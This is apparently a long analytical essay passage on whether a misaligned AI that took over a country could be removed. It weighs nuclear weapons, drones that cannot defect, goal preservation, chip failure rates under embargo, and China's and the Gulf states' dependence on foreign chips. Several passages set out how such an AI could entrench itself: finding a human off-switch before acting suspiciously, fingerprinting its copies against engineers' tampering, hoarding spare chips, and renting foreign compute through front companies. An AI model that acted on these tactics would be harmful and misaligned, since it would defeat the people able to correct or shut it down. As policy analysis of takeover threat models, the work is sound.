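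How well this deters outsiders depends on who they are. A government that cares deeply about the captured population will be easy to deter, while one that fears for its own survival may go ahead regardless. Reversal would then still be possible, but with many more deaths, so a captured autocracy could be harder to recover in that sense without being any less likely to be recovered. In an open economy that depends on AI, a shutdown would harm the decision-makers' own citizens, which may deter the decision-makers even more.

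### Nuclear weapons

If a chip embargo is too slow, outsiders may have to bomb data centers or power stations, and few governments would do that to a country with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons offer much less protection against embargoes. The United Nations has kept sanctions on North Korea since the country's first nuclear test in 2006. So nuclear weapons would protect the AI mainly from bombing, which could work before it adapted, while leaving it exposed to embargoes, which might take too long.

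An AI that wanted to keep running would have good reasons to avoid a nuclear war. It would depend on a power grid and a few large buildings, and retaliation could destroy them all in an hour. But outsiders couldn't use this to remove it, because an AI that expected to be shut down anyway would have much less to lose by launching. People have some idea of what a human dictator wants to save, such as his life, his family or his place in history, but they might not know what a misaligned AI was trying to protect, or whether it cared about its survival at all.

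The AI might not control the weapons. A cautious ruler could have kept the missile launch systems off any computer network, and the human crews might refuse an order that made no sense to them. In that case, the crews could be among the few people in the country still able to disobey the AI.

The argument applies to any country with nuclear weapons, including democracies such as the United States, Britain, France and India. It gives no reason to think that AI control of a small dictatorship without nuclear weapons would be hard to reverse. Political structure still makes some difference, because in a pluralistic economy many of the people trying to switch off the AI would be inside the country. Nuclear weapons would be of little use against a regulator near the data center, for example, since a strike could destroy the data center too.

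### Forces that cannot defect

In December 1989, the Romanian army changed sides, and Ceaușescu fled the capital within hours despite his many agents and informers. Forethought regards people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. Automation removes that check, because drones won't desert as soldiers might when they find relatives in the crowd. Strikes also have little effect if machines can do the strikers' work.

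This seems to me the strongest reason to expect permanence, because it would rule out a way dictatorships have often ended. It would also leave outsiders without officials to pressure. Governments often freeze the foreign bank accounts of generals and ministers in the hope that they will turn against their leader, but that is useless if no general commands anything.

The AI wouldn't have to automate the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for some successful coups, as long as the rest of the armed forces did not intervene. A small force of reliable drones might therefore keep a much larger human army from intervening. By the same reasoning, though, a small part of the army might be enough to retake the data centers if it could act before the drones responded.

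Machines can't defect as soldiers can, but someone else may be able to take control of them. Forethought warns that if AI from one developer designs most of a country's military systems, those systems may share software and flaws. An attacker who found a few of those flaws could disable or seize most of the force at once. Forethought describes this as a way to stage a coup, but foreign governments could also use it against the AI in a captured state. They might be able to direct a thousand identical drones with one false command, whereas they would have to win over a human army unit by unit.

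The AI would look for the same flaws and try to repair them first. Forethought similarly recommends that developers share AI with powerful hacking abilities first with the people who secure critical systems, and only later more widely. The outcome would probably depend on which side had the better AI and more computing power to run it. If the rest of the world were intact, that would favor the outsiders, at least against a small country.

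Forethought also proposes that autonomous weapons should have a remote off-switch under human control, hard-coded so that it doesn't depend on the AI's learned behavior. A dictator might want one as protection against his own weapons, but he would worry that a rival or a foreign spy could get hold of it. If the switch still worked when the AI took control, whoever held it might disarm the AI quickly, so an AI that planned ahead would try to find the switch before doing anything suspicious.

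### Goals that do not drift

Human regimes also change from within, because the founders die and their successors believe in the cause a little less. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a regime could use AI to prevent this by saving a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and repeatedly replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Forethought also describes a way to protect models from tampering. Developers compute a digital fingerprint from the numbers that make up a model and store it in several safe places. If anyone alters the model, the fingerprint no longer matches. A misaligned AI could use the same method to check that no engineer had secretly changed its copies.

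*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, as the best extended discussion of how a regime could make its values permanent. They argue that AI could preserve a detailed description of a set of goals almost perfectly, because computers can detect and correct errors in stored data. Institutions run by such AI could then pursue those goals for millions of years or longer. If so, nobody could defeat a misaligned AI simply by waiting for its goals to change or for a reformer to rise through the regime's ranks.

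However, the argument is mainly about change from within. In Finnveden and his co-authors' scenario for such extreme stability, most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and given it the power to defend itself against outside threats. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar assumption when it suggests that a global government could last for an extremely long time because it would have no competition from other states. A single captured country would still have plenty of competitors, which could invade it, hack it or refuse to trade with it, however faithfully it preserved its goals.

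Competition would also make it risky for the AI to stay the same. If it kept the old snapshot while foreign AI systems improved, those systems would get better at finding flaws in its drones and networks. If it trained a more capable successor, it would have to make sure the successor shared its goals, the problem its own developers had failed to solve.

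## How fast computing power would decline without new chips

Both cases depend on how long the chips in a captured state would keep working after a cut-off. If most of them failed within two years, the governments blockading the state might only have to wait, but if most lasted ten years, those governments would need another way to remove the AI. Estimates of how long an AI chip lasts range from one year to more than eight, partly because people use "lifetime" to mean different things.

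A chip's physical lifetime ends when it breaks permanently. Its economic lifetime ends when it costs more to run than it earns, which can happen while it still works. Its frontier lifetime ends when newer chips are so much better that nobody trains leading models on it any more.

Most public argument is about economic lifetimes. In *AI Chip Lifespans*, a December 2025 post from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), Mihir Kshirsagar argues that newer chips do so much more work per watt that an H100 may no longer earn enough to cover its electricity. The price of renting an H100 had fallen from a peak of more than $8 an hour to about $2.10 by that month. Kshirsagar therefore doubts that chips stay economical for the five or six years over which companies write them off. To estimate frontier lifetimes, the research group Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication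 of the last top-ten model trained on it. The median across five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, was 3.9 years.

An AI under embargo couldn't trade its old chips for new ones, so it would have little reason to care about resale value or rental prices. It would run each chip until it broke, as long as it had the electricity. The frontier lifetime would matter only when the AI had to compete with AI systems abroad. AI Impacts gives GPUs a lifetime of five to seven years, which is close to the write-off period, so the estimate may reflect when companies replace their chips rather than when the chips fail.

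### Where the 9 percent figure comes from

An often-quoted estimate is that 9 percent of data center GPUs fail each year. It comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta described training a large language model on up to 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article for the website Tom's Hardware, scaled these up to a full year. The calculation is:

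(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.091

Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* later reported that Meta had found "an annual failure rate of 9 percent," but Meta had counted interruptions, and an interruption is not always a dead chip. (Even the count is slightly uncertain. Meta's table gives faulty GPUs as 30.1 percent of interruptions, which fits 126 cases better than 148 and would lower the result to about 8 percent, although the column of counts only adds up to 419 with 148.)

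A single crashed process can halt a whole training run, but the same chip can often start again at once. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such crashes, gives the example of a memory error that kills one process but leaves the GPU usable without a reset. It cites two studies of how often a restart on the same equipment was enough. At ByteDance, restarting the training job resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large jobs. In a study of 256 GPUs, restarting the processes could resolve 73 percent of failures. Applying either figure would lower the 9 percent.

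One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that three servers in a cluster of 63 accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which describes training on a cluster of thousands of GPUs, notes that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair. Meta's 220 GPU interruptions may therefore have involved far fewer than 220 chips.

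The result also depends on which interruptions count as failures. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses one failure per 50,000 hours of H100 use, or about 17 percent a year. That rate matches the Llama 3 run if all 419 interruptions count, including those caused by software bugs and maintenance.

Newer data from Meta suggest a lower rate. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in GPU computation and high-bandwidth memory caused 30 percent of them. With eight GPUs per server, the method that gave 9 percent a year for Llama 3 gives about 3 percent here, or about 5 percent if it includes faults in devices on the server's internal connections, some of which were GPUs. Part of the improvement came from aggressively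 removing malfunctioning GPUs, so the job's failure rate may be lower than the whole fleet's. Meta also traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven machines.

Lablup's cluster of 504 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, had ten GPU failures in 55 days. Scaled up in the same way, that is 13 percent of the GPUs a year. But the standard remedy for all ten errors was to restart the software, reset the GPU or reboot the server.

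### How often operators had to replace a chip

Replacements are a much better guide to physical lifetime than interruptions. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta, a university supercomputer in Illinois with 448 A100s (the generation before the H100) and 608 H100s. Over 895 days, the A100s had 14,821 critical errors, about 13 per chip per year. The operators replaced four A100s, all because they would no longer start up. Over 146 days, the H100s had 1,821 critical errors, and the operators replaced two whose memory had failed.

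That is about 0.4 percent of the A100s and 0.8 percent of the H100s a year. At those rates, 96 to 98 percent of the chips would still be working after five years.

Chips in a captured state may well fail faster than Delta's did. Delta's A100s were busy only 51 percent of the time and its H100s 41 percent, while an AI short of hardware might run its chips constantly. Two replacements are also too few to establish a failure rate, since a true rate anywhere from 0.1 to 3 percent a year could easily produce two. The H100s were also new. Each H100 has 512 spare rows of memory to replace rows that go bad, no more than the A100 has, although Delta's H100s had more than twice as much memory. Cui and colleagues recorded eight cases in which an H100 failed to replace a bad row. If chips gradually use up their spare rows, more of them will fail as they age.

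Titan, an older US supercomputer, ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026), which uses Titan's records to test a method of predicting failures, reports that 4,220 of 19,319 chips had at least one serious failure in nearly seven years. A serious failure meant that the chip lost contact with the rest of the machine or had a memory error it could not correct. That is 22 percent of the chips, or about 3.5 percent a year if every chip was in place throughout. The annual rate would be higher if many were installed late or removed early. Some of these chips presumably worked again after their first failure.

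Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* collects more evidence of this kind. Titan's successor, Summit, ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that its operators ever bought a second set. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Google has described running eight-year-old chips of its own design at full load. None of this shows how many individual chips failed. A company can keep a server for six years while replacing half its parts, and as Goedecke points out, Amazon might have had a stock of unused A100s to swap in.

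The main evidence for a much shorter life is a claim, reported by Shilov, that a GPU under heavy use would last one or two years, "three years at the most." An anonymous investor posted the claim on social media and attributed it to an unnamed architect at Google's parent company. Shilov could not verify it. Goedecke thinks the quotation comes from a service that pays industry insiders for interviews, which would reward them for sounding certain. I give it very little weight compared with the records of Titan and Delta.

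Stronger evidence for fast losses comes from IBM. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI services running through hardware failures, reports that IBM found that 2 to 5 percent of its AI hardware failed each month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If this figure counts servers, each with eight GPUs and many other parts, the rate per chip would be much lower. But an embargo would end vendor repairs, so some faults that are temporary at IBM would be permanent in a captured state.

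### A formula for the remaining chips

Suppose that every working chip has the same chance of failing in any given month, however old it is. The number still working after *t* years is then:

N(t) = N₀·e^(−λt) + (P/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

- N(t) is the number of working chips after *t* years.
- N₀ is the number at the time of the cut-off, including any in storage.
- λ (lambda) is the rate of permanent failure per year, so λ = 0.09 means that failures occur at a rate of 9 per 100 working chips a year.
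- P is the number of new chips that the state makes or smuggles in each year.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718.

The first term is the number of original chips still working, and the second is the number of later arrivals still working. If no new chips arrive, P is zero and so is the second term. A state that starts with 100,000 chips would then have the following numbers left.

| Rate of loss (λ) | Basis | After 5 years | After 10 years |
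|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | A100s replaced on Delta | 98,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.008 | H100s replaced on Delta | 96,000 | 92,000 |
| 0.03 | GPU interruptions in Meta's newer data | 86,000 | 74,000 |
| 0.09 | GPU interruptions in the Llama 3 run | 64,000 | 41,000 |
| 0.33 | Average life of three years | 19,000 | 4,000 |

The last row is a generous reading of the Google architect's remark. If no chip lasted more than three years, none would be left after five.

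Half of the chips would be gone after about two years at λ = 0.33, eight years at 0.09 and 23 years at 0.03. I would guess that the true rate for a well-kept fleet is between 0.01 and 0.09, because most interruptions are not permanent failures and Delta's chips ran under easy conditions. If so, an embargo on chips alone would take about eight years or more to halve the AI's computing power.

Even modest smuggling would slow the decline. With 3,000 new chips a year and λ = 0.09, the state would have about 76,000 chips after five years, compared with 64,000 with no new chips. The stock would eventually settle at P/λ, or about 33,000, where new chips replace those that fail. To keep all 100,000 running, the state would need 9,000 new chips a year at λ = 0.09, or 33,000 a year at λ = 0.33. For China, P would be well above zero because Huawei makes AI chips there.

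Assuming that chips fail at the same rate regardless of age probably overestimates how long the AI's computing power would last. Goedecke reproduces survival curves for the Titan supercomputer, whose cabinets drew in cold air from below. In the lowest and coolest of the three sections, more than 95 percent of the chips survived three years. After six years, survival in that section was above 90 percent in the best-cooled positions but only a little over 60 percent in the worst-cooled. If survival in the worst-cooled positions was also near 95 percent at three years, the rate of loss there must have risen from about 2 percent a year to about 15 percent. An embargo on new chips could therefore have little visible effect for three years and then reduce computing power much faster.

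### Spares, salvaged parts and lighter use

A working GPU also becomes unusable if the server around it breaks. In the Llama 3 run, 21 interruptions came from power supplies, network cards, processors and other server parts besides the GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that means about 7 percent of servers would have such a fault each year. If all these faults were permanent and nobody repaired them, each would leave eight working GPUs idle, and the effective rate of loss would rise from 9 percent to 16 percent a year. After five years, about 45,000 of the 100,000 chips would be usable, instead of 64,000.

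Salvage could undo most of this. As GPUs died, technicians could move working power supplies and network cards from their servers into others that needed them, and the supply of these parts would grow as more GPUs failed. Salvage works less well for the GPU itself because its high-bandwidth memory is in the same package as the processor, so a technician can't simply replace a bad memory stack. Memory was the largest single cause of interruptions in the newer Meta data. On Delta, the H100s also share a module with the server's main processor, which leaves fewer separate parts to swap.

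This work needs skilled people or machines that can replace them, though perhaps only a few. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days while training Llama 3, because software detected most faults and restarted the job. Someone still had to repair the faulty servers afterward. Delta's staff often had to empty a server of other work before they could reset it, which in one case took 23 hours.

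Spare chips serve two purposes, and the number needed for each is very different. Some temporarily replace machines that are waiting for a reset, and the same few can do this for years. Cui and colleagues calculated that a month-long job on 608 H100s would need about 5 percent more chips for this purpose to stay almost continuously available. Other spares permanently replace chips that have died, so that reserve shrinks with every failure.

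An AI that did not need all 100,000 of its chips could store half of them and use those to replace the ones that failed. If stored chips do not age, which is roughly true when they stay cool and dry, it could keep 50,000 running for 11 years at λ = 0.09, or three years at λ = 0.33. If it ran all 100,000 from the start, it would have 50,000 left after about eight years at the lower rate, or two at the higher. But it would have much more computing power in the meantime, which an AI trying to build its own chip factories before the embargo took effect might prefer.

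It could also run every chip at lower utilization, which Shilov notes prolongs a GPU's life. Delta's low replacement rate is consistent with this, but the comparison with Meta is weak evidence because the two operators counted different things.

### Cooling, power and networks

The formula assumes chips fail independently, but a fire or a broken chiller can disable thousands within hours. In a state with three equally sized data centers, losing one would remove a third of the AI's computing power at once, about as much as five years of wear at λ = 0.09.

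In normal operation, the supporting equipment seems fairly reliable. Only two of the 678 interruptions in the newer Meta data came from cooling. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper about faults in data center networks, cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba. In a month, 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their nearest switch failed, and 0.051 percent of those switches crashed or had a critical error. Both rates are below 1 percent a year. A failed switch can cut off every server that depends on it, but Alibaba connects each server to two switches.

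These figures come from companies that can get a new pump when one fails. Without replacements, a cooling system might lose one pump and then its backup, leaving the whole hall without cooling. Failing cooling would also slow chips and shorten their lives before it shut them down. Meta's chips ran 1 to 2 percent slower in the middle of the day because they slow down automatically in warmer air. Titan's chips in the worst-cooled positions failed much sooner than those in the best-cooled positions in the same building.

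The same is true of electricity. A state that had to ration fuel might keep its newest chips running and switch off the older ones, which do less work per watt. Economic lifetime would then matter again, with power rather than money as the limit. But the idle chips could still serve as spares, so a fuel shortage could slow the wear on the fleet while cutting the AI's capacity.

### Better algorithms against worn-out chips

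An AI could lose chips without becoming weaker if it learned to do more with each one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means developers can reach the same level of ability with roughly a sixth of the computing power they needed a year earlier.

Wear is a small effect by comparison. An AI could make up for the losses by becoming 9 percent more efficient each year at λ = 0.09, or 39 percent at λ = 0.33. If it matched the sixfold rate for five years, its efficiency would rise by a factor of 6⁵, or 7,776, and losing four-fifths of its chips would hardly matter.

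An isolated AI probably could not match that rate. Many competing laboratories produced those gains, with growing numbers of chips for experiments. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do, but that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. In the captured state, research would compete with policing for a shrinking stock of chips.

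On the other hand, an algorithm is much easier to smuggle than a server. The AI could read published research, and its hackers might steal the rest. Cutting off data would slow this down, but one person with a memory stick could carry in a year's worth of papers. If most new methods reached the AI this way, it could improve almost as fast as its rivals without doing much research of its own.

The AI might also refuse some efficiency improvements. Many come from training a new model, which might not share the old one's goals. Software that runs the existing model faster carries much less of that risk. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, reports an analyst's estimate that such software can make a five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as when it was new. A gain of that size, 15 to 25 percent a year, would offset λ = 0.09 but not λ = 0.33. After five years at 0.09, the 64,000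 surviving chips would do as much work as 130,000 to 190,000 chips running at the original speed. But most of these gains come early in a chip's life, so an AI that began with well-tuned software would gain less. In addition, the engineers who wrote the software worked for companies that wanted to sell more chips, and the AI would have to do their work itself or steal it.

### Ruling at home and competing abroad

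How long the AI could stay in power depends on how many chips it needs as well as on how fast it loses them. If it needs at least N_min to control the population and gets no new ones, the time until it falls below that level is:

t = ln(N₀/N_min) / λ

where ln is the natural logarithm. Starting from 100,000 chips, an AI that needed 50,000 would have about eight years at λ = 0.09. If it needed only 10,000, it would have 26 years. Even at λ = 0.33, that would give it seven.

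Nobody seems to have estimated how much computing power it would take to rule a country, but the amount should depend mainly on how many people, cameras and drones the country has, and those numbers don't rise when laboratories abroad build better models. Police work can also run on old hardware. The analysts Ma quotes point out that a larger number of older chips can often substitute for newer ones when running a finished model. The number of chips needed at home might also fall over time as the AI's software improved.

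Competing abroad would be harder, because foreign AI systems would keep improving. Suppose that the isolated AI doubles its efficiency every year while the rest of the world improves its efficiency sixfold. After five years at λ = 0.09, the isolated AI can do about 20 times as much as when the embargo began. But its rivals can do almost 8,000 times as much as before, even if they have added no chips, so it has fallen behind by a factor of nearly 400. The doubling is an illustrative assumption, and the sixfold rate may not last, but the AI could clearly become much better at running its own country while losing the ability to compete with foreign AI systems.

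The two needs are connected, because better foreign AI would make the police network harder to defend against hackers. A chip embargo might therefore do more by widening the gap between foreign AI and the ruling AI than by reducing computing power as chips fail. The wider gap would help only if outsiders were willing to attack and the AI's drones and data centers had flaws they could exploit from abroad. An AI that ran its police on isolated networks, with simple software and little contact with the outside world, could fall far behind and still be very hard to remove.

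## Which autocracies depend on imported chips and foreign industry

The case for easier reversal assumes that the state's industrial base is too narrow to replace what an embargo cuts off. That is true of some autocracies, but China, the largest, makes more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and designs its own AI chips.

| | China | Russia | Gulf monarchies | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
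| AI chips | Makes about 1.5 million a year, many with foreign parts; also imports and smuggles | Makes almost none; buys through other countries | Make none; buy from US companies on US terms | Makes none; could get them only by smuggling |
| Chipmaking tools | Makes some; needs Dutch, Japanese and US machines for the hardest steps | Old imported machines | None | Almost none |
| Energy | Imports most of its oil but generates its own electricity | Exports oil, gas and coal | Export oil and gas | Own coal and hydropower, with chronic shortages; imports oil |
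| Spare parts | Makes most | Imports many, increasingly from China | Import most | Makes simple ones; imports the rest |
| Share of world manufacturing | More than 25 percent | 1 to 2 percent | 1 to 2 percent together | Below 0.1 percent |
| Who could cut it off | The US, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, for chips and tools | Mainly China | The US, for chips | China and, to a lesser extent, Russia |

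The manufacturing shares are rough, and North Korea publishes no usable figures.

Imported energy does not look like a weak point for the computers in any of the first three columns. China buys most of its oil abroad, but its power stations run mainly on domestic coal, water, wind and sunlight, so an oil embargo would stop trucks and aircraft long before it stopped a data center. North Korea is the exception, because a large data center would strain its grid even without an embargo.

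Russia and North Korea both depend heavily on China. It became Russia's main source of electronics and machine tools after Western governments restricted exports in 2022, and it accounts for nearly all of North Korea's recorded trade. If an AI captured either state, cutting off its supplies would mostly require China's consent, which is simpler than getting five suppliers to cooperate. But China might well refuse, since it has long preferred a stable North Korea to a collapsing one, and other countries could then do little more than raise the prices the captured state pays.

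North Korea also has very few advanced chips for an AI to run on. In Turchin's scenario, an AI takes over one country before it attacks the rest. If that country were North Korea, the AI would have to start by smuggling in chips or running on computers abroad.

### China's shortage of memory

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. In a 2026 study of the company, Epoch AI estimates that it will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. The gap is much wider in computing power, where Huawei's output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

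High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips Huawei can finish. According to Epoch AI, the 1.5 million chips of 2026 get their memory from four places:

- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity.
- 430,000 use foreign HBM, either from a stockpile or smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out during 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, when Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year.

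The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks high for 2026, and the forecast for 2028 relies on an expansion that has barely started. Reuters reported that only 20 to 30 percent of the advanced HBM chips from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, are usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader (cited in Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). CXMT expected to begin limited production by the end of 2026. In late November, Downing wrote that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet (2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*).

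However, an earlier forecast of shortage proved too pessimistic. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. It concluded that Huawei could not make even a million chips that year without more foreign HBM. It dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei designed half of its 2026 chips around slower memory and intended them for processing the text or images that go into a model. That step needs a lot of arithmetic but less traffic to and from memory than writing the answer. An AI that watched a population through cameras would take in a lot of data and write very little, so these chips might suit it well.

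### What China could keep running

The formula for the remaining chips can show how a cut-off would affect China, but it needs a starting stock and a yearly addition. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by estimating how much work China's AI companies do. A colleague of its author had counted chips and reached 2.7 million, though the author admits that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The 2.7 million includes Western computers that Chinese companies rent, which they would lose on the first day of a cut-off. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies about 2 million at the end of 2025, so 2 million is a reasonable, slightly cautious starting stock.

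If chips fail at λ = 0.09, and Huawei adds the 1 million H100-equivalents a year that Epoch AI projects for 2028, the stock in millions after five years is:

2·e^(−0.45) + (1/0.09)(1 − e^(−0.45)) ≈ 1.3 + 4.0 = 5.3

Lower rates of production give smaller stocks.

| Added each year (H100-equivalents) | Basis | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No new chips | 1.3 million | 0.8 million |
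| 120,000 | 2026 output with Chinese HBM only | 1.8 million | 1.6 million |
| 500,000 | The same, plus chips with slower memory | 3.3 million | 4.1 million |
| 1 million | Projected 2028 output with Chinese HBM only | 5.3 million | 7.4 million |

If China loses 9% of its chips a year (λ = 0.09), it needs to add 180,000 H100-equivalents annually to maintain its stock of 2 million. If chips lasted three years on average (λ = 0.33), it would need 660,000, which is still less than the output projected for 2028. So China's computing power would probably still grow each year under a chip embargo that began around then, although China would have much less than if it could buy chips abroad.

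The additions could be larger or smaller than this. They count only Huawei's chips, and Epoch AI assumes that other Chinese chip designers take a quarter to a third of CXMT's HBM. An AI that controlled the state could redirect that memory to whichever chip it preferred. But Epoch AI also assumes that memory remains the limit on output through 2028. Output would be lower if the factories that make processors or join them to memory became the limit first. The failure rates come from Nvidia's chips, and Huawei's may be less durable.

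China would still fall far behind the rest of the world. If Nvidia's output stayed at 23 million H100-equivalents a year and its chips failed at the same rate, it would add about 93 million to the world's stock in five years, while all of China would have 5.3 million. Nvidia's output will probably grow. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter was growing about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies already owned only a little over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.

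This gap matters mainly if outsiders intend to defeat the AI with better AI. China's domestic chip supply could also be far larger by 2030. Epoch AI roughly estimates Huawei's output that year at 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, using optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories. An embargo on China that looked promising in 2026 might therefore be hopeless by 2030.

### Foreign machines in Chinese factories

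The yearly additions depend on factories full of foreign equipment. The hardest machines to replace are the ones that print circuits onto silicon. US-led controls keep ASML's most advanced models out of China, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese substitutes will arrive before 2030. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's processors, instead uses older machines and prints fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and wastes more chips. According to Patel and colleagues, ASML could still sell China an older model good enough for this as of September 2025.

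Making HBM requires a different set of machines, which thin the memory chips, drill tiny holes through them, fill the holes with copper and stack the layers. Companies in Japan, the United States, Austria and the Netherlands lead in most of this equipment. According to Epoch AI, US rules cover the deposition machines that fill the holes but only some of the machines that drill them. China can freely buy most of the equipment that aligns and bonds the layers, and it has been buying a lot. At Besi, a Dutch company that makes bonding machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter.

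A complete cut-off would stop new machines, spare parts and visits from the manufacturers' engineers, but the machines already in China would keep working for a while. Nobody outside the industry seems to have estimated how long. If Huawei's output started at 1 million H100-equivalents a year and then shrank by a quarter every year as machines broke, China's stock would be about 3.3 million after five years and 2.6 million after ten, more than it started with. If output started at 500,000 and shrank at the same rate, the stock would be about 2.3 million after five years and 1.7 million after ten.

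Chinese companies have prepared for export restrictions on chipmaking tools. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, and that Huawei has spent more than $9 billion on tools, both to use and to copy. Japan and the Netherlands often adopted American restrictions about six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese buyers time to place rush orders.

Supplier governments would also have to agree on a cutoff, and they already disagree about restricting chipmaking tools. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes an American bill that would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, putting up to $9 billion in sales at risk. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister called the bill "extremely unwise" and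 that the EU's trade commissioner raised serious concerns. People's Daily is a Chinese state newspaper with an incentive to highlight such disputes, but the officials it quotes made their objections in public. They were objecting to a measure against an ordinary rival, though, and an AI takeover might unite the suppliers quickly if they believed it had happened.

China could also retaliate. It restricted exports of rare earth minerals and magnets during the dispute over chips, and Patel and colleagues quote the US commerce secretary as saying that renewed Nvidia sales were needed to resume those shipments. Governments that stopped trading with China would also lose access to the world's largest manufacturer.

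### Owning chips and renting AI

A state that makes no chips can either own imported ones or use AI that runs on someone else's. The second arrangement is much easier to cut off. If a ministry uses a foreign model over the Internet, the chips and the model stay abroad, and the provider can end the service at once.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that on June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, including customers who reached the models through big cloud companies. The more widely used model returned internationally on July 1. Lawyers commented that no government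 had previously enforced export controls on access to a running model, as opposed to shipments of chips or copies of the model.

If a misaligned AI ruled a country through a service like this, the provider could reverse the capture within hours by shutting the service down, provided the company was willing and the AI had not copied itself elsewhere. The shutdown would leave the police network and the power grid without their controller, but people inside the country would be free to take over.

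An AI could protect itself somewhat by renting chips abroad and running a copy of itself on them. The data center's owner could still switch the machines off, but would first have to find out who the customer was. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that US lawmakers worry about Chinese companies getting around export controls by using computers remotely. A small closed state could try the same through front companies, though an AI that planned to stay in power would presumably want to move to chips inside the country as soon as it could.

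Running AI on a domestic system need not be expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic system for sensitive government work would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, though they expect single training runs for leading models to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. An AI that already rules a country needs to keep running, but it can postpone training a successor.

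The Gulf monarchies are investing heavily in AI, but their chips and much of their expertise are American. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has a framework agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN plans 2.2 gigawatts of data centers. The UAE had to accept US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

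No other autocracies in the table depend so completely on a single supplier for so many chips. But they may own or host millions of chips by the time anyone wants to cut them off. Woodward and Rogoyski say a 100,000-GPU cluster needs 130 to 180 megawatts. At that rate, the planned Emirati campus could hold 2.8 to 3.8 million GPUs, more than China's entire starting stock in the calculation above, in a country of about 11 million people. Even if the campus started with 2.8 million and received no more, it would have more than a million left after ten years at λ = 0.09.

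Much of that campus has been planned but not built, and foreign customers would use a good part of it. While American companies operated the machines, they could lock out a government that tried to use them. A captured government could send soldiers to seize the buildings, but it would then need passwords, software and technicians. About nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreigners, including many of the people who keep its industry working, and the AI would have to persuade or force them to stay. Broken chillers would also need quick repair because of the desert heat. A Gulf state has serious weaknesses, but a shortage of new chips would be among the slowest to take effect.

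Democracies also import chips. The European Union plans four or five AI centers with about 100,000 processors each, and it will import those processors. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that even the United States relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips.

### Stockpiles and smuggling

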